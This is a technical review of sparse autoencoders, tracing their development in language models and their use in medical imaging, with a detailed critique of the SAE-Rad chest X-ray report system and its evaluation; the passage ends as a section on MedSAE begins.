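# Sparse autoencoder features in medical imaging: what carries over from language models

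## What sparse autoencoders do and what they found in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger model's internal activations as a short list of active "features", many of which a person can name. Researchers developed the method on language models, mostly in 2023 and 2024. Others have since applied it to models that analyze chest X-rays, mammograms, CT and MRI scans, and tissue slides.

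The medical work starts from the problem that a model may reliably detect fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray without anyone knowing what the numbers inside it represent. Nobody can then tell whether the model responds to the fluid or to a confounder, something that accompanies the disease in the data, such as a drain a doctor has already inserted. Good accuracy on images from the same hospital doesn't show which, because the drain and the disease appear together in those images.

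### Why the numbers inside a model are hard to read

An image model turns each image, or each patch of it, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that later stages of the model use. Language models do the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined a layer of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports, that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. Many medical image models are foundation models, trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, so a single embedding holds far more information than any one diagnosis needs.

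A single position in the list (a "neuron") can sometimes be interpreted by collecting the inputs that raise its value, but more often it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a neuron in an older vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An auditor can learn very little from a neuron like that. A monosemantic unit, which responds to a single concept, would be far more useful.

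The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

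When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and the network's nonlinear steps can remove small false readings, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. Elhage and colleagues studied this in toy networks and warned that it was very unclear which results would generalise to real ones.

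Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires on only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, which makes it polysemantic, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. This result, along with failed attempts to train networks without polysemantic neurons, persuaded them to leave the model unchanged and decompose its embeddings after training.

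Taking embeddings apart requires some assumptions, which Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Geometry of Concepts*: a network computes features, each feature is a single direction in the embedding space, an embedding is the sum of its features' directions weighted by their strengths, and only a few strengths are nonzero on any one input. The single-direction assumption is the shakiest. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a line.

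### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an embedding x and computes a strength for each entry of a large dictionary. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and b_e are learned offsets. The decoder then tries to rebuild the embedding from the strengths:

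$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction in the embedding space, and the pair of direction and strength is what the literature calls a feature (some papers say "latent"). Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right term, the L1 penalty, increases with every feature's strength and so pushes most strengths to zero. L0 is the average number of features active on one input.

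The dictionary normally has more entries than the embedding has numbers. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, training on 8 billion embeddings. Training uses no labels, and the loss does not measure what features mean or what the larger model does next with the embedding. A well-trained SAE can therefore still consist of features that nobody can name or that the model never uses.

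A case small enough to do by hand shows why sparsity matters so much. Suppose a model has two numbers in which to store three findings, and gives them three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart: a pacemaker at (1, 0), fluid around the lung at (−0.5, 0.87), a rib fracture at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a finding back, take the dot product of the embedding with its direction and apply ReLU. (This is the read-out of the toy models, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes it, with the offset left at zero.)

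If the image shows only fluid, at strength 2, its embedding is (−1, 1.73). The dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, which gives the correct reading of 0, 2, 0, even though the embedding represents three findings with only two numbers.

If the image shows a pacemaker and fluid, each at strength 1, the embedding is (0.5, 0.87), the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both findings are detected, but at half their true strength. With a pacemaker at strength a and fluid at strength b, the readings are a − b/2 and b − a/2, so a pacemaker twice as strong as the fluid reduces the fluid reading to 0. If all three findings are present at equal strength, the embedding is (0, 0) and all three readings are 0.

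In a real embedding with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, compared with ½ in the example. A trained encoder can also adjust its weights and offsets to allow for overlaps. But interference grows with the number of features active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that a purely linear read-out needs a width of nearly the square of the number of active features.

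### The variants in use

The L1 penalty, the original way to get sparsity, makes every feature strength too low and removes the weakest features, an effect researchers call shrinkage. For one active feature of true strength a, the strength c that minimises (a − c)² + λc is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Training can also reduce the penalty without making the features any sparser, by making strengths small and directions long, which leaves the rebuilt embedding unchanged. To prevent this, some SAEs hold the directions at length one, and others multiply each strength by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

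Gated SAEs split the encoder into two parts, one that selects which features are on and one that estimates how strong they are. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part, so it doesn't push the strengths down. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) built their chest X-ray system on a modified gated encoder. They report a lower L0 and a lower reconstruction error on their data than with an SAE that uses an L1 penalty.

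TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k largest strengths on each input, setting the rest to zero. The loss is then the rebuilding error alone, and as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) points out, nothing pushes the surviving strengths down. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found on GPT-4 embeddings that, at 128 active features and equal rebuilding error, TopK did less damage to the language model's predictions than other activation functions did. However, a fixed k gives a normal chest film the same number of features as one full of tubes and wires. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the kB largest strengths across a batch of B inputs, so that each input has k active features only on average. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports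 that BatchTopK had lower rebuilding error than TopK on two small language models, with 32 active features on average.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, deal with a different fault. A large dictionary tends to break a broad concept into many narrow ones, and the narrow ones can swallow part of the broad one. In the toy data of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where "child" features never occur without their "parent" (as a comma is always a punctuation mark), an ordinary SAE switched the parent off whenever a child came on. This is feature absorption. In a chest X-ray model it would mean, say, a "medical device" feature that is silent on pacemakers because pacemakers have their own. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the embedding several times over, from its first m₁ features, then its first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary,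 and its loss is the sum of the errors:

$$L = \sum_j \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert^2$$

plus, in practice, a small term against dead features, those that never activate. The early features therefore have to stay broad. Measured on the language model Gemma-2-2B, such SAEs showed much less absorption and splitting than other designs, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adds that the nesting does not cure these faults completely.

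### Naming features and testing the names

A trained SAE produces thousands of features that are numbered but not named. In automated naming, a language model receives inputs on which a feature is active, usually with some on which it is not, and writes a short description of what the active ones have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) then had the language model use each description to predict the feature's strength on other text, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Scores varied among the first five features in one of their dictionaries. "The number '5'", with some personal names and nouns mixed in, scored 0.57, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than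 having no description.

Detection scoring is an easier test, in which a second model is given the feature's name and predicts whether the feature is active at all on each new input. The result is often reported as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that are predicted). On a test set that is half active and half inactive, coin flips score 0.5, but a model that answers "active" every time scores 0.67. A name as vague as "findings on a chest X-ray" can therefore reach 0.67 without helping the model separate active inputs from inactive ones.

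The choice of examples also matters, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept on the inputs that activate them most but respond to several at moderate strengths. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from the whole range of activations. In radiology, the type of input given to the naming model matters too. Abdulaal and colleagues gave theirs the radiologists' reports for the images with the highest activation. Bouzid and colleagues also supplied only text, because other researchers had questioned how reliably general-purpose models of the GPT-4 series understand chest X-rays. A name obtained this way describes what radiologists wrote, so if a feature responds to the make of the scanner and no report mentions the scanner, the name will be wrong or empty.

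People may also label the same feature differently. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) imagine physicians naming a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin". One might call it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina".

Names and scores concern only when a feature is active. Whether the larger model uses the feature is a separate matter, and finding out means interfering with the model while it runs. Deletion subtracts the feature's share from the embedding,

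$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and lets the model carry on. If the output stays as it was, the model did not depend on the feature for that input, or had the same information elsewhere. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αd_i, with a positive α to bring the concept out and a negative one to suppress it. The multiple is awkward to choose: too small and nothing happens, too large and the embedding no longer resembles anything the model met in training. Bouzid and colleagues score steering on two counts, on-target change (did the report change in the intended respect?) and off-target change (what else changed?). The off-target count is the more telling of the two, since a hard enough push in almost any direction will alter a report somehow.

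### What the method found in language models

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single layer, about the simplest language model that still resisted explanation. They looked closely at one dictionary of 4,096 features, one of which responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. The share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was most weakly active. The feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a neighbouring feature fired instead. Deleting the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responded to Arabic in the same way, and across the top 20 examples of each neuron in the layer, Arabic appeared only once in total.

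They had picked that feature because it was easy to check, so they also scored a wider sample blind. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a guess about what it represented. The median feature scored 12, on a scale where 8 roughly marked "quite interpretable". The annotator was one of the paper's authors, and the sample was small, with 162 features and neurons in total. Automated naming and scoring with a language model also ranked features above neurons.

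Two of their controls are directly relevant to medicine. In one, they shuffled the language model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. It still produced features, but these responded mostly to single words or to sets of contexts that looked arbitrary, so the richer features in the trained model reflected something it had learned and not the text alone. In the other, they trained a second language model from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. The second model had the same design and training data, and the researchers call this the most minimal form of universality one could hope for.

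They also found that one feature could split into several as the dictionary grew. With 512 entries, there was one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. With 16,384, there were many more. So there is no single correct number of features to find, and a concept may be missing only because the dictionary was too small to give it a separate feature.

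Cunningham and colleagues worked with somewhat larger public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and compared SAE features with older ways of splitting up an embedding, such as principal component analysis. The features scored higher on automated naming, clearly in early layers but barely in the last. To test whether the features affected the model's output, they had it complete sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", while copying in feature strengths from a version of the sentence with another name in place of Bob. Changing the model's prediction to the new name took fewer features than principal components. In a separate case study, deleting a feature for apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

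In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. Until then, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt embeddings accounted for at least 65% of the variance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The share of dead features rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. These results made the method popular, and researchers later examined how much it adds to simpler tools.

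Researchers soon applied SAEs to image models as well. Abdulaal and colleagues list SAEs from 2024 on CLIP (a general image-text model), the older vision network InceptionV1 and a foundation model for tissue slides. Bouzid and colleagues report that Stevens and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to interpret and control vision models, and that Pach and colleagues (2025) studied an image encoder's features and then used them to steer the language model attached to it. MAIRA-2 also feeds the output of an image encoder into a language model.

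### How medical images differ

Frontal chest X-rays look much alike, with the same ribs, heart shadow and pose. Abdulaal and colleagues describe their data as smaller and significantly more homogeneous than most general text or image collections. Much of the variation between films comes from body size, positioning and exposure. Because an SAE is trained to account for variance, many of its features may represent these differences rather than disease.

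Bouzid and colleagues also had much less training data. They used 34.7 million token embeddings from 158,555 chest X-ray studies, less than 1/200 of the 8 billion embeddings used to train the language-model SAE with the Arabic feature. Arabic script made up 0.13% of that SAE's training text, or roughly ten million tokens, whereas a finding present in 0.13% of the X-ray studies would occur in about 200 of them. Many important findings are rare, and some are also subtle. A small nodule covers a tiny part of the image, and if it changes the embedding only slightly, leaving it out barely increases the SAE's reconstruction error. Under an L1 penalty, the SAE drops any signal weaker than λ/2.

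The sparsity penalty can make an SAE merge confounded findings into one feature. Suppose a collapsed lung and a chest drain always occur together, and their directions in the embedding are at right angles, each with strength 1. Representing them with two separate features gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the embedding equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The SAE will therefore tend to merge the two, and researchers may well label the merged feature "collapsed lung". The SAE can learn to separate them only from images that show one without the other.

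Hospitals keep radiologists' written reports with millions of scans. This is an advantage for medicine because a model that names features can work from expert text, while a natural-image project might have only a caption or nothing. The reports cover what the radiologist thought worth mentioning, so the feature names reflect the same selection.

### Five tests of transfer

A medical study can support the claims from language models to very different degrees, depending on which of the following it has checked.

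1. The features rebuild the embedding. Studies report this as the share of variance explained at a given L0, or, more usefully, as how well the model still performs when the rebuilt embedding replaces the original. By that standard the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues kept 79% of what its layer contributed to prediction. A high average can hide the loss of precisely the small findings that a clinician cares about.

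2. The names predict activity on new images. This calls for held-out cases, and preferably for hard negatives: a name like "left-sided pleural effusion" proves little against normal films and a good deal against right-sided effusions.

3. Changing a feature changes the output, and changes it specifically. Deleting or steering an effusion feature should alter what the model concludes about effusion and leave the heart size and the pacemaker alone.

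4. The features recur across training runs and across sites. Recurrence across runs has a benchmark in the 0.72 from the one-layer language models. Recurrence across hospitals, with other scanners, other patients and other reporting habits, is a harder demand than anything in the founding papers.

5. The features help with a clinical task. The fair comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained with labels directly on the embedding, which is cheap and often strong. The usual yardstick is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Help can also mean exposing a confounder that the probe's score conceals. Metzger and colleagues see SAEs in this role, as tools for auditing a model after training, which cannot by themselves establish that its recommendation is correct or safe.

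## Writing chest X-ray reports from image features

Abdulaal and colleagues released SAE-Rad in October 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first system to use SAE features for a practical task on medical images. It writes the "findings" section of a chest X-ray report, which describes what the image shows. SAE-Rad splits the image encoder's output into features, looks up a written description of each active one, and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, combine the descriptions into a paragraph. Models such as MAIRA-2 instead rely on a language model fine-tuned on X-rays and reports.

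### From X-ray to features

The encoder is Rad-DINO, a version of the general image model DINOv2 that Microsoft researchers trained further on chest X-rays. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes training it on 838,000 X-rays without any reports. Abdulaal and colleagues used the published weights, which were trained only on public datasets. During training, one copy of the network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to predict another copy's embeddings of those patches. It also receives small crops of an image and learns to match the other copy's embedding of the larger view.

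Rad-DINO divides an X-ray into 1,369 patches and produces an embedding for each. It also produces a "class token", an embedding of 768 numbers for the whole image. SAE-Rad uses only the class token.

Because Rad-DINO learns from images alone, its embeddings contain a lot that radiologists don't write down. Pérez-García and colleagues trained linear probes on X-rays with no reported abnormality. The probes predicted the patient's sex with 99.6% accuracy from Rad-DINO's embeddings and 86.0% from those of BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on images paired with text. They predicted which of five bands the patient's body mass index fell in with 71.3% and 54.2% accuracy, respectively. An SAE trained on Rad-DINO may therefore learn many features that reports can't help us name.

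The X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations. Abdulaal and colleagues kept frontal images whose reports had a findings section or, failing that, an "impression" (the radiologist's summary). This left 239,931 images for training and 3,403 for testing.

Their gated SAE had 49,152 features, 64 for each number in the class token. None were dead, and an average of 13.6 were active on each image, together explaining 84.3% of the variance. By these figures, the average feature was active on only about 66 training images (239,931 × 13.6 / 49,152). Many of those images may show the same people, since MIMIC-CXR has nearly three training examinations per patient. If most of a feature's top images came from one patient, it would be hard to tell which of that patient's characteristics the feature responds to.

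The features include pacemakers, a sideways curve of the spine, fluid around one lung, bowel obstruction, piercings, and deep brain stimulators, which doctors implant to treat Parkinson's disease. One responds to X-rays with inverted brightness. Others combine several things. One of these responds to "female radiographs with no pathology", and another to a line in the right jugular vein together with the wires that close the breastbone after heart surgery. One would expect the second combination if the sparsity penalty merges findings that often occur together. Such a feature is monosemantic only if "a patient recovering from heart surgery" counts as a single concept.

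### Naming features from reports

To name a feature, the researchers gave Claude the reports for the ten images that activated it most, without the images themselves. They asked Claude to reason through what the reports had in common and then give one specific explanation, joining several elements with "and" if necessary but avoiding "or".

The paper includes one full example of Claude's reasoning. Claude noted an enlarged heart in eight of the ten reports (though it then counted seven) and an abnormal aorta in five of those eight. The other two reports mentioned neither. Claude named the feature as an enlarged heart in conjunction with abnormalities of the aorta, which fits only half of the ten reports. The feature might instead respond to large hearts, or to older patients, in whom both findings are common. Ten reports are too few to tell, and the instruction to join elements with "and"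 makes Claude more likely to combine the findings.

The feature names also reflect reporting habits. Radiologists routinely list what they did not find, so one feature in the study is named "absence of pneumothorax" (a pneumothorax is air around the lung). They also compare images with earlier ones. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) say in *MAIRA-2* that about 75% of MIMIC-CXR reports mention a comparison. A class token computed from a single image has no information about change over time, so if a feature's name includes "unchanged", that word can only have come from the reports.

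Each feature's description is based on only its ten strongest activations, but SAE-Rad uses that description at every activation strength, even though a moderately active feature may be less specific. The researchers tested the descriptions indirectly, by scoring the reports that Claude wrote from them, and did not compute detection scores.

### From features to a report

For a new X-ray, the system collects the descriptions of all the active features and gives each an importance score between 0 and 1, based on the feature's strength. Claude receives this list and writes at most six sentences. The researchers warned it that some descriptions might be wrong and told it to resolve conflicts by favoring the descriptions with higher importance scores or by following the majority.

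Claude can also receive the "indication", which is the reason for the X-ray, and up to three of the patient's earlier reports. Some published examples contain details that a chest X-ray can't show. One mentions the patient's history of melanoma. Another suggests that an enlarged heart shadow might reflect a "waxing and waning" collection of fluid around the heart, though a single image can't show change over time.

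### The 2024 scores

Abdulaal and colleagues compared SAE-Rad with a baseline that copies the report of the training image whose class token is nearest. They also ran CheXagent, a chest X-ray model trained on 1.1 million scans, and quoted published scores for MAIRA-2 and its predecessor, MAIRA-1.

RadFact, introduced by Bannur and colleagues, uses a language model to compare a generated report with the radiologist's. Its precision is the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports, and its recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports. The F1 score combines the two. For Macro-F1-14, a program labels both reports for 14 categories, such as pleural effusion, and averages the categories' F1 scores with equal weight. BLEU-4 measures overlap in wording.

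| System | RadFact F1 | Macro-F1-14 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training image | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-1 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 14.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

SAE-Rad clearly beat CheXagent on the 14 categories. Its lead on RadFact was 0.3 points, reported without a confidence interval. Microsoft's published interval for MAIRA-2's RadFact precision on MIMIC-CXR is about one point either side of the estimate. The low BLEU-4 score matters less, since nobody had trained Claude to imitate these radiologists' style.

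The paper claims that SAE-Rad achieved 92.1% of MAIRA-1's performance and 89.9% of MAIRA-2's. These figures seem to refer to macro-F1-14, but the table gives 89% and 82% on that measure, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference. The 89.9% matches the average of SAE-Rad's ratios to MAIRA-2 across four scores from the same labelling program, two of which cover only five common findings. The same calculation for MAIRA-1 gives 95.1%, so the 92.1% may be a misprint. On RadFact, SAE-Rad reached 78% of MAIRA-1's score and 74% of MAIRA-2's.

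These comparisons are rough because the MAIRA-2 scores come from 2,461 examinations, not SAE-Rad's 3,403 images, and MAIRA-2 can also use a side view and the previous X-ray. Pérez-García and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They attached a fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters to Rad-DINO and gave it one frontal image and no patient history. It scored 31.9 on macro-F1-14, with a 95% interval of 30.4 to 33.3. SAE-Rad scored slightly higher, at 34.3, but on a different selection of test images and with access to text about the patient. So a fixed list of described features seems to identify common findings about as well as a fine-tuned model using the same family of encoder, which is probably the best result in the SAE-Rad study.

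Abdulaal and colleagues estimate that SAE-Rad cost $3.25 to train, compared with $4,000 for MAIRA-2. The $3.25 almost certainly excludes the cost of the 49,152 requests to Claude needed to name every feature. Their estimate of the cost per report also assumes a version of SAE-Rad that joins the descriptions without a language model, but the version they scored uses one.

### Report generation since 2024

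Fine-tuned models have since improved considerably. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, trained MAIRA-X on 3.1 million examinations from the Mayo Clinic. After further training on MIMIC-CXR, it scored 47.2 on macro-F1-14. Its RadFact precision was 61.0 and its recall was 55.1, for an F1 of about 58. SAE-Rad's 34.3 is now closer to the 34.7 that *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reports for a small system with 1 billion parameters.

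Sharma and colleagues also had nine radiologists review 600 examinations without knowing whether each report was AI-written or original. The radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the original ones. They would have left 79.4% of the AI reports and 84.5% of the original ones unchanged. The differences were small but statistically significant. A study like this is much stronger evidence of clinical quality than any score in the table above.

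The choice of automatic score can also change which system looks better. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's evaluation, compares two versions of a radiology model on how well their reports match the findings and diagnoses in the original reports. One version scored higher on the standard measure (49.7% to 43.1%), but the other scored higher when a stronger evaluator was used (73.0% to 68.9%).

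Normal X-rays also make report scores hard to interpret. The best-scoring reports in *MAIRA-1* (2023) were mostly for cases without findings, where radiologists use standard phrases. *RadMatch* (2026), which compares reports finding by finding, gave MAIRA-2 an error score of 0.369 on 590 mostly less complicated examinations. A fixed report describing a normal chest scored 0.381, a difference within the margin of error.

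An empty report missed an average of 0.65 findings per examination in that set and 2.86 in MIMIC-CXR, which SAE-Rad used, so the fixed report would be a weaker baseline there.

### What affected the reports

Abdulaal and colleagues tested SAEs of different sizes and densities on 60 randomly chosen X-rays, using an earlier version of their instructions to Claude. RadFact F1 was 29.5 with 32 features per number in the class token, 33.8 with 64, and 32.2 with 128. They then weakened the sparsity penalty on the SAE with 64 features per number, which raised the number of active features per image from 13.6 to 28.4. Explained variance rose from 84.3% to 88.5%, but RadFact F1 fell to 29.7.

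The largest dictionary also reconstructed the class token better than the middle one, explaining 90.9% of the variance, but it didn't produce better reports. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the features are useful for this task. The researchers suggest that small dictionaries merge too much, while very specific features are hard to name because the reports lack the detail needed. A denser SAE also gives Claude about twice as many descriptions to reconcile, including more from weakly active features.

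These differences are uncertain. Sixty reports of about six sentences each contain roughly 350 sentences, so chance alone could move a precision of 35% by about five points in either direction. Using the same 60 images for every setting reduces the uncertainty in the comparisons, but the study doesn't report by how much.

Giving Claude more text had a larger effect than most changes to the SAE. RadFact F1 was 32.7 without the indication, 35.2 with it, and 38.5 with earlier reports as well. The improvement came from recall, which rose from 28.2 to 39.8, while precision fell slightly from 38.8 to 37.3. This makes sense because a patient who had a pacemaker and a curved spine last month will usually still have both, but it also means Claude can get a finding right without using the image. To measure what the features contribute, the researchers would need to give Claude the same text without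 the features, and their published comparisons don't include this.

### Redrawing the X-ray

The researchers also tested two features by changing them and looking at the effect on an image. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to redraw MIMIC-CXR X-rays from their class tokens. They then set one feature to a new strength β, decoded the result, and added back the part of the class token that the SAE fails to reconstruct. (The paper prints this correction with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The diffusion model therefore receives

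$$z' = z + (\beta - h_i)\, d_i$$

where z is the original class token, h_i is the feature's original strength, and d_i is its direction. This is the same operation as steering, with the result shown as a picture.

The researchers added a feature by setting β to 15 and removed it by setting β to 0. Adding feature 311 produced a pacemaker in the redrawn X-ray, and removing it made the pacemaker disappear. Feature 162 did the same for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Subtracting one image from the other showed where the X-ray had changed, a method they call unsupervised segmentation. They suggest using these maps to show which part of an X-ray a sentence in the report refers to.

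The redrawn images provide some independent support for the feature names, because Claude chose the names from reports alone and the diffusion model learned only from images and class tokens. If feature 311 represented something else that radiologists often mention alongside pacemakers, a pacemaker would be unlikely to appear in the redrawn image.

However, the diffusion model uses correlations in MIMIC-CXR to fill in everything that 768 numbers don't specify. Patients with pacemakers often have enlarged hearts. If adding the pacemaker feature also enlarged the heart in the image, the feature's direction could represent both, or the diffusion model could have learned to draw them together. The diffusion model might also draw a clear pacemaker but leave out other information in the feature. The same ambiguity would affect features for chest drains and collapsed lungs.

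Researchers could test the method by adding random directions of the same length, to see how much the image changes when the direction means nothing. They could pass the redrawn X-ray back through Rad-DINO and count how many other features had changed. They could also ask radiologists who don't know which feature was changed to describe the difference. Abdulaal and colleagues instead show examples for two features, which they selected by looking through the images that activated each feature most. Both features involve large, obvious structures. The diffusion model works at 128 × 128 pixels, so each pixel covers roughly 3 mm of the chest, and a small nodule or a fine fracture would be hard to show.

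Even a perfect set of redrawn images would show only what a feature's direction represents to the diffusion model. Rad-DINO doesn't make diagnoses, so the images would not show that the direction affects one.

### The reader study

A radiologist reviewed 30 reports, containing 165 sentences, on ten X-rays. Each X-ray had one report from SAE-Rad, one from CheXagent and one copied from the nearest training image. The radiologist did not know the source of each report, and could keep, edit or delete each sentence. The main text calls the radiologist a specialist, but the appendix gives the grade as ST3, the third year of specialty training in the UK.

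The radiologist changed or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences (76%), 52 of CheXagent's 62 (84%), and 35 of the baseline's 44 (80%). Most of the changes had no clinical importance, but three of those to SAE-Rad's sentences, eight to CheXagent's and five to the baseline's had significant clinical implications. Abdulaal and colleagues take this as evidence that their method has potential in clinical use.

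With ten X-rays and one reader, the study is too small to rank the systems. A few decisions going the other way would have removed SAE-Rad's advantage, and no second radiologist checked how consistent the decisions were. The copied reports also needed fewer changes in total than SAE-Rad's, because they were shorter. The main problem is that the radiologist didn't review any of the original reports for the same X-rays, so it is hard to tell how much of the 80% overall rate of changes is due to poor reports and how much to a strict reader.

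In a similar review of MAIRA-2, Bannur and colleagues found that a thoracic radiologist accepted 123 of 135 sentences (91%) without changes. The dataset and the reader were different, so this figure isn't directly comparable with SAE-Rad's 24%, but the gap is still too large to support much confidence in SAE-Rad's drafts.

The researchers reasonably object to judging the system by RadFact alone, because a correct sentence can count as an error if the original report doesn't mention the finding. In one example, SAE-Rad described a dialysis catheter that was visible in the image but not mentioned in the radiologist's report. The true accuracy could therefore be higher than the score. But RadFact can't distinguish a correct addition from an invented one, and the only reader in the study still wanted to change three quarters of the sentences.

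### How faithful are the reports?

Abdulaal and colleagues describe SAE-Rad as "verifiably faithful" to the image encoder, unlike a fine-tuned language model, which might write things with no basis in the encoder's output. Their system does have an advantage here, because for every report a user can inspect the active features, their strengths, their descriptions and the images that activate them most. If the report mentions a pacemaker but no pacemaker feature is active, the user has good reason to distrust it.

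That guarantee covers only part of the process. The feature strengths come from the encoder, although the SAE leaves 15.7% of the variance unexplained. The descriptions come from radiologists' reports on other patients, and can be wrong even when the strengths are right. Claude then chooses which descriptions to use, and may add information from the indication or earlier reports. A sentence in the final report can therefore be true or false regardless of whether the encoder represented the finding correctly.

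The claim that SAE-Rad reverse-engineers the encoder's computations is also too strong. The SAE decomposes the class token, which is the end result of those computations, so it doesn't show how Rad-DINO computed it. It also can't show which features a report-writing model relies on, because Claude never receives the embedding. To study that, researchers need features from inside the model that writes the report, the approach Bouzid and colleagues later took with MAIRA-2.

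Fine-tuned models have their own problems with faithfulness. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout point out in *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?* that a model can score well on the text of its reports without using fine visual detail. SAE-Rad would allow a more direct test than most such models. A researcher could delete the pacemaker feature, have Claude write the report again, and check whether the pacemaker disappears while everything else stays the same. Repeating this across many features, with and without earlier reports, would measure how much the text depends on the image. Abdulaal and colleagues changed features to redraw X-rays, but did not publish this test for the reports.

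## Lung fields, implants and disease in a chest X-ray model's features

Abdulaal and colleagues named features from radiologists' reports, so some names included things that no image could show. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) named theirs from the X-rays themselves. Many of the names describe the lung fields, the areas of an X-ray where the lungs appear. Others combine a disease with a medical device, such as a collapsed lung with tubes. This matters because a model that responds to the tubes can appear to detect the disease.

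### From MedCLIP to 8,192 features

MedCLIP maps chest X-rays and medical text into a shared embedding space. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) explains that training makes an image and a text similar to the extent that they share concepts from a standard medical vocabulary, so it doesn't need each image's own report. X-rays with the same findings should therefore get similar embeddings even if they look different. Rad-DINO, the encoder behind SAE-Rad, was trained without such guidance, so one would expect MedCLIP's features to match diagnoses more often.

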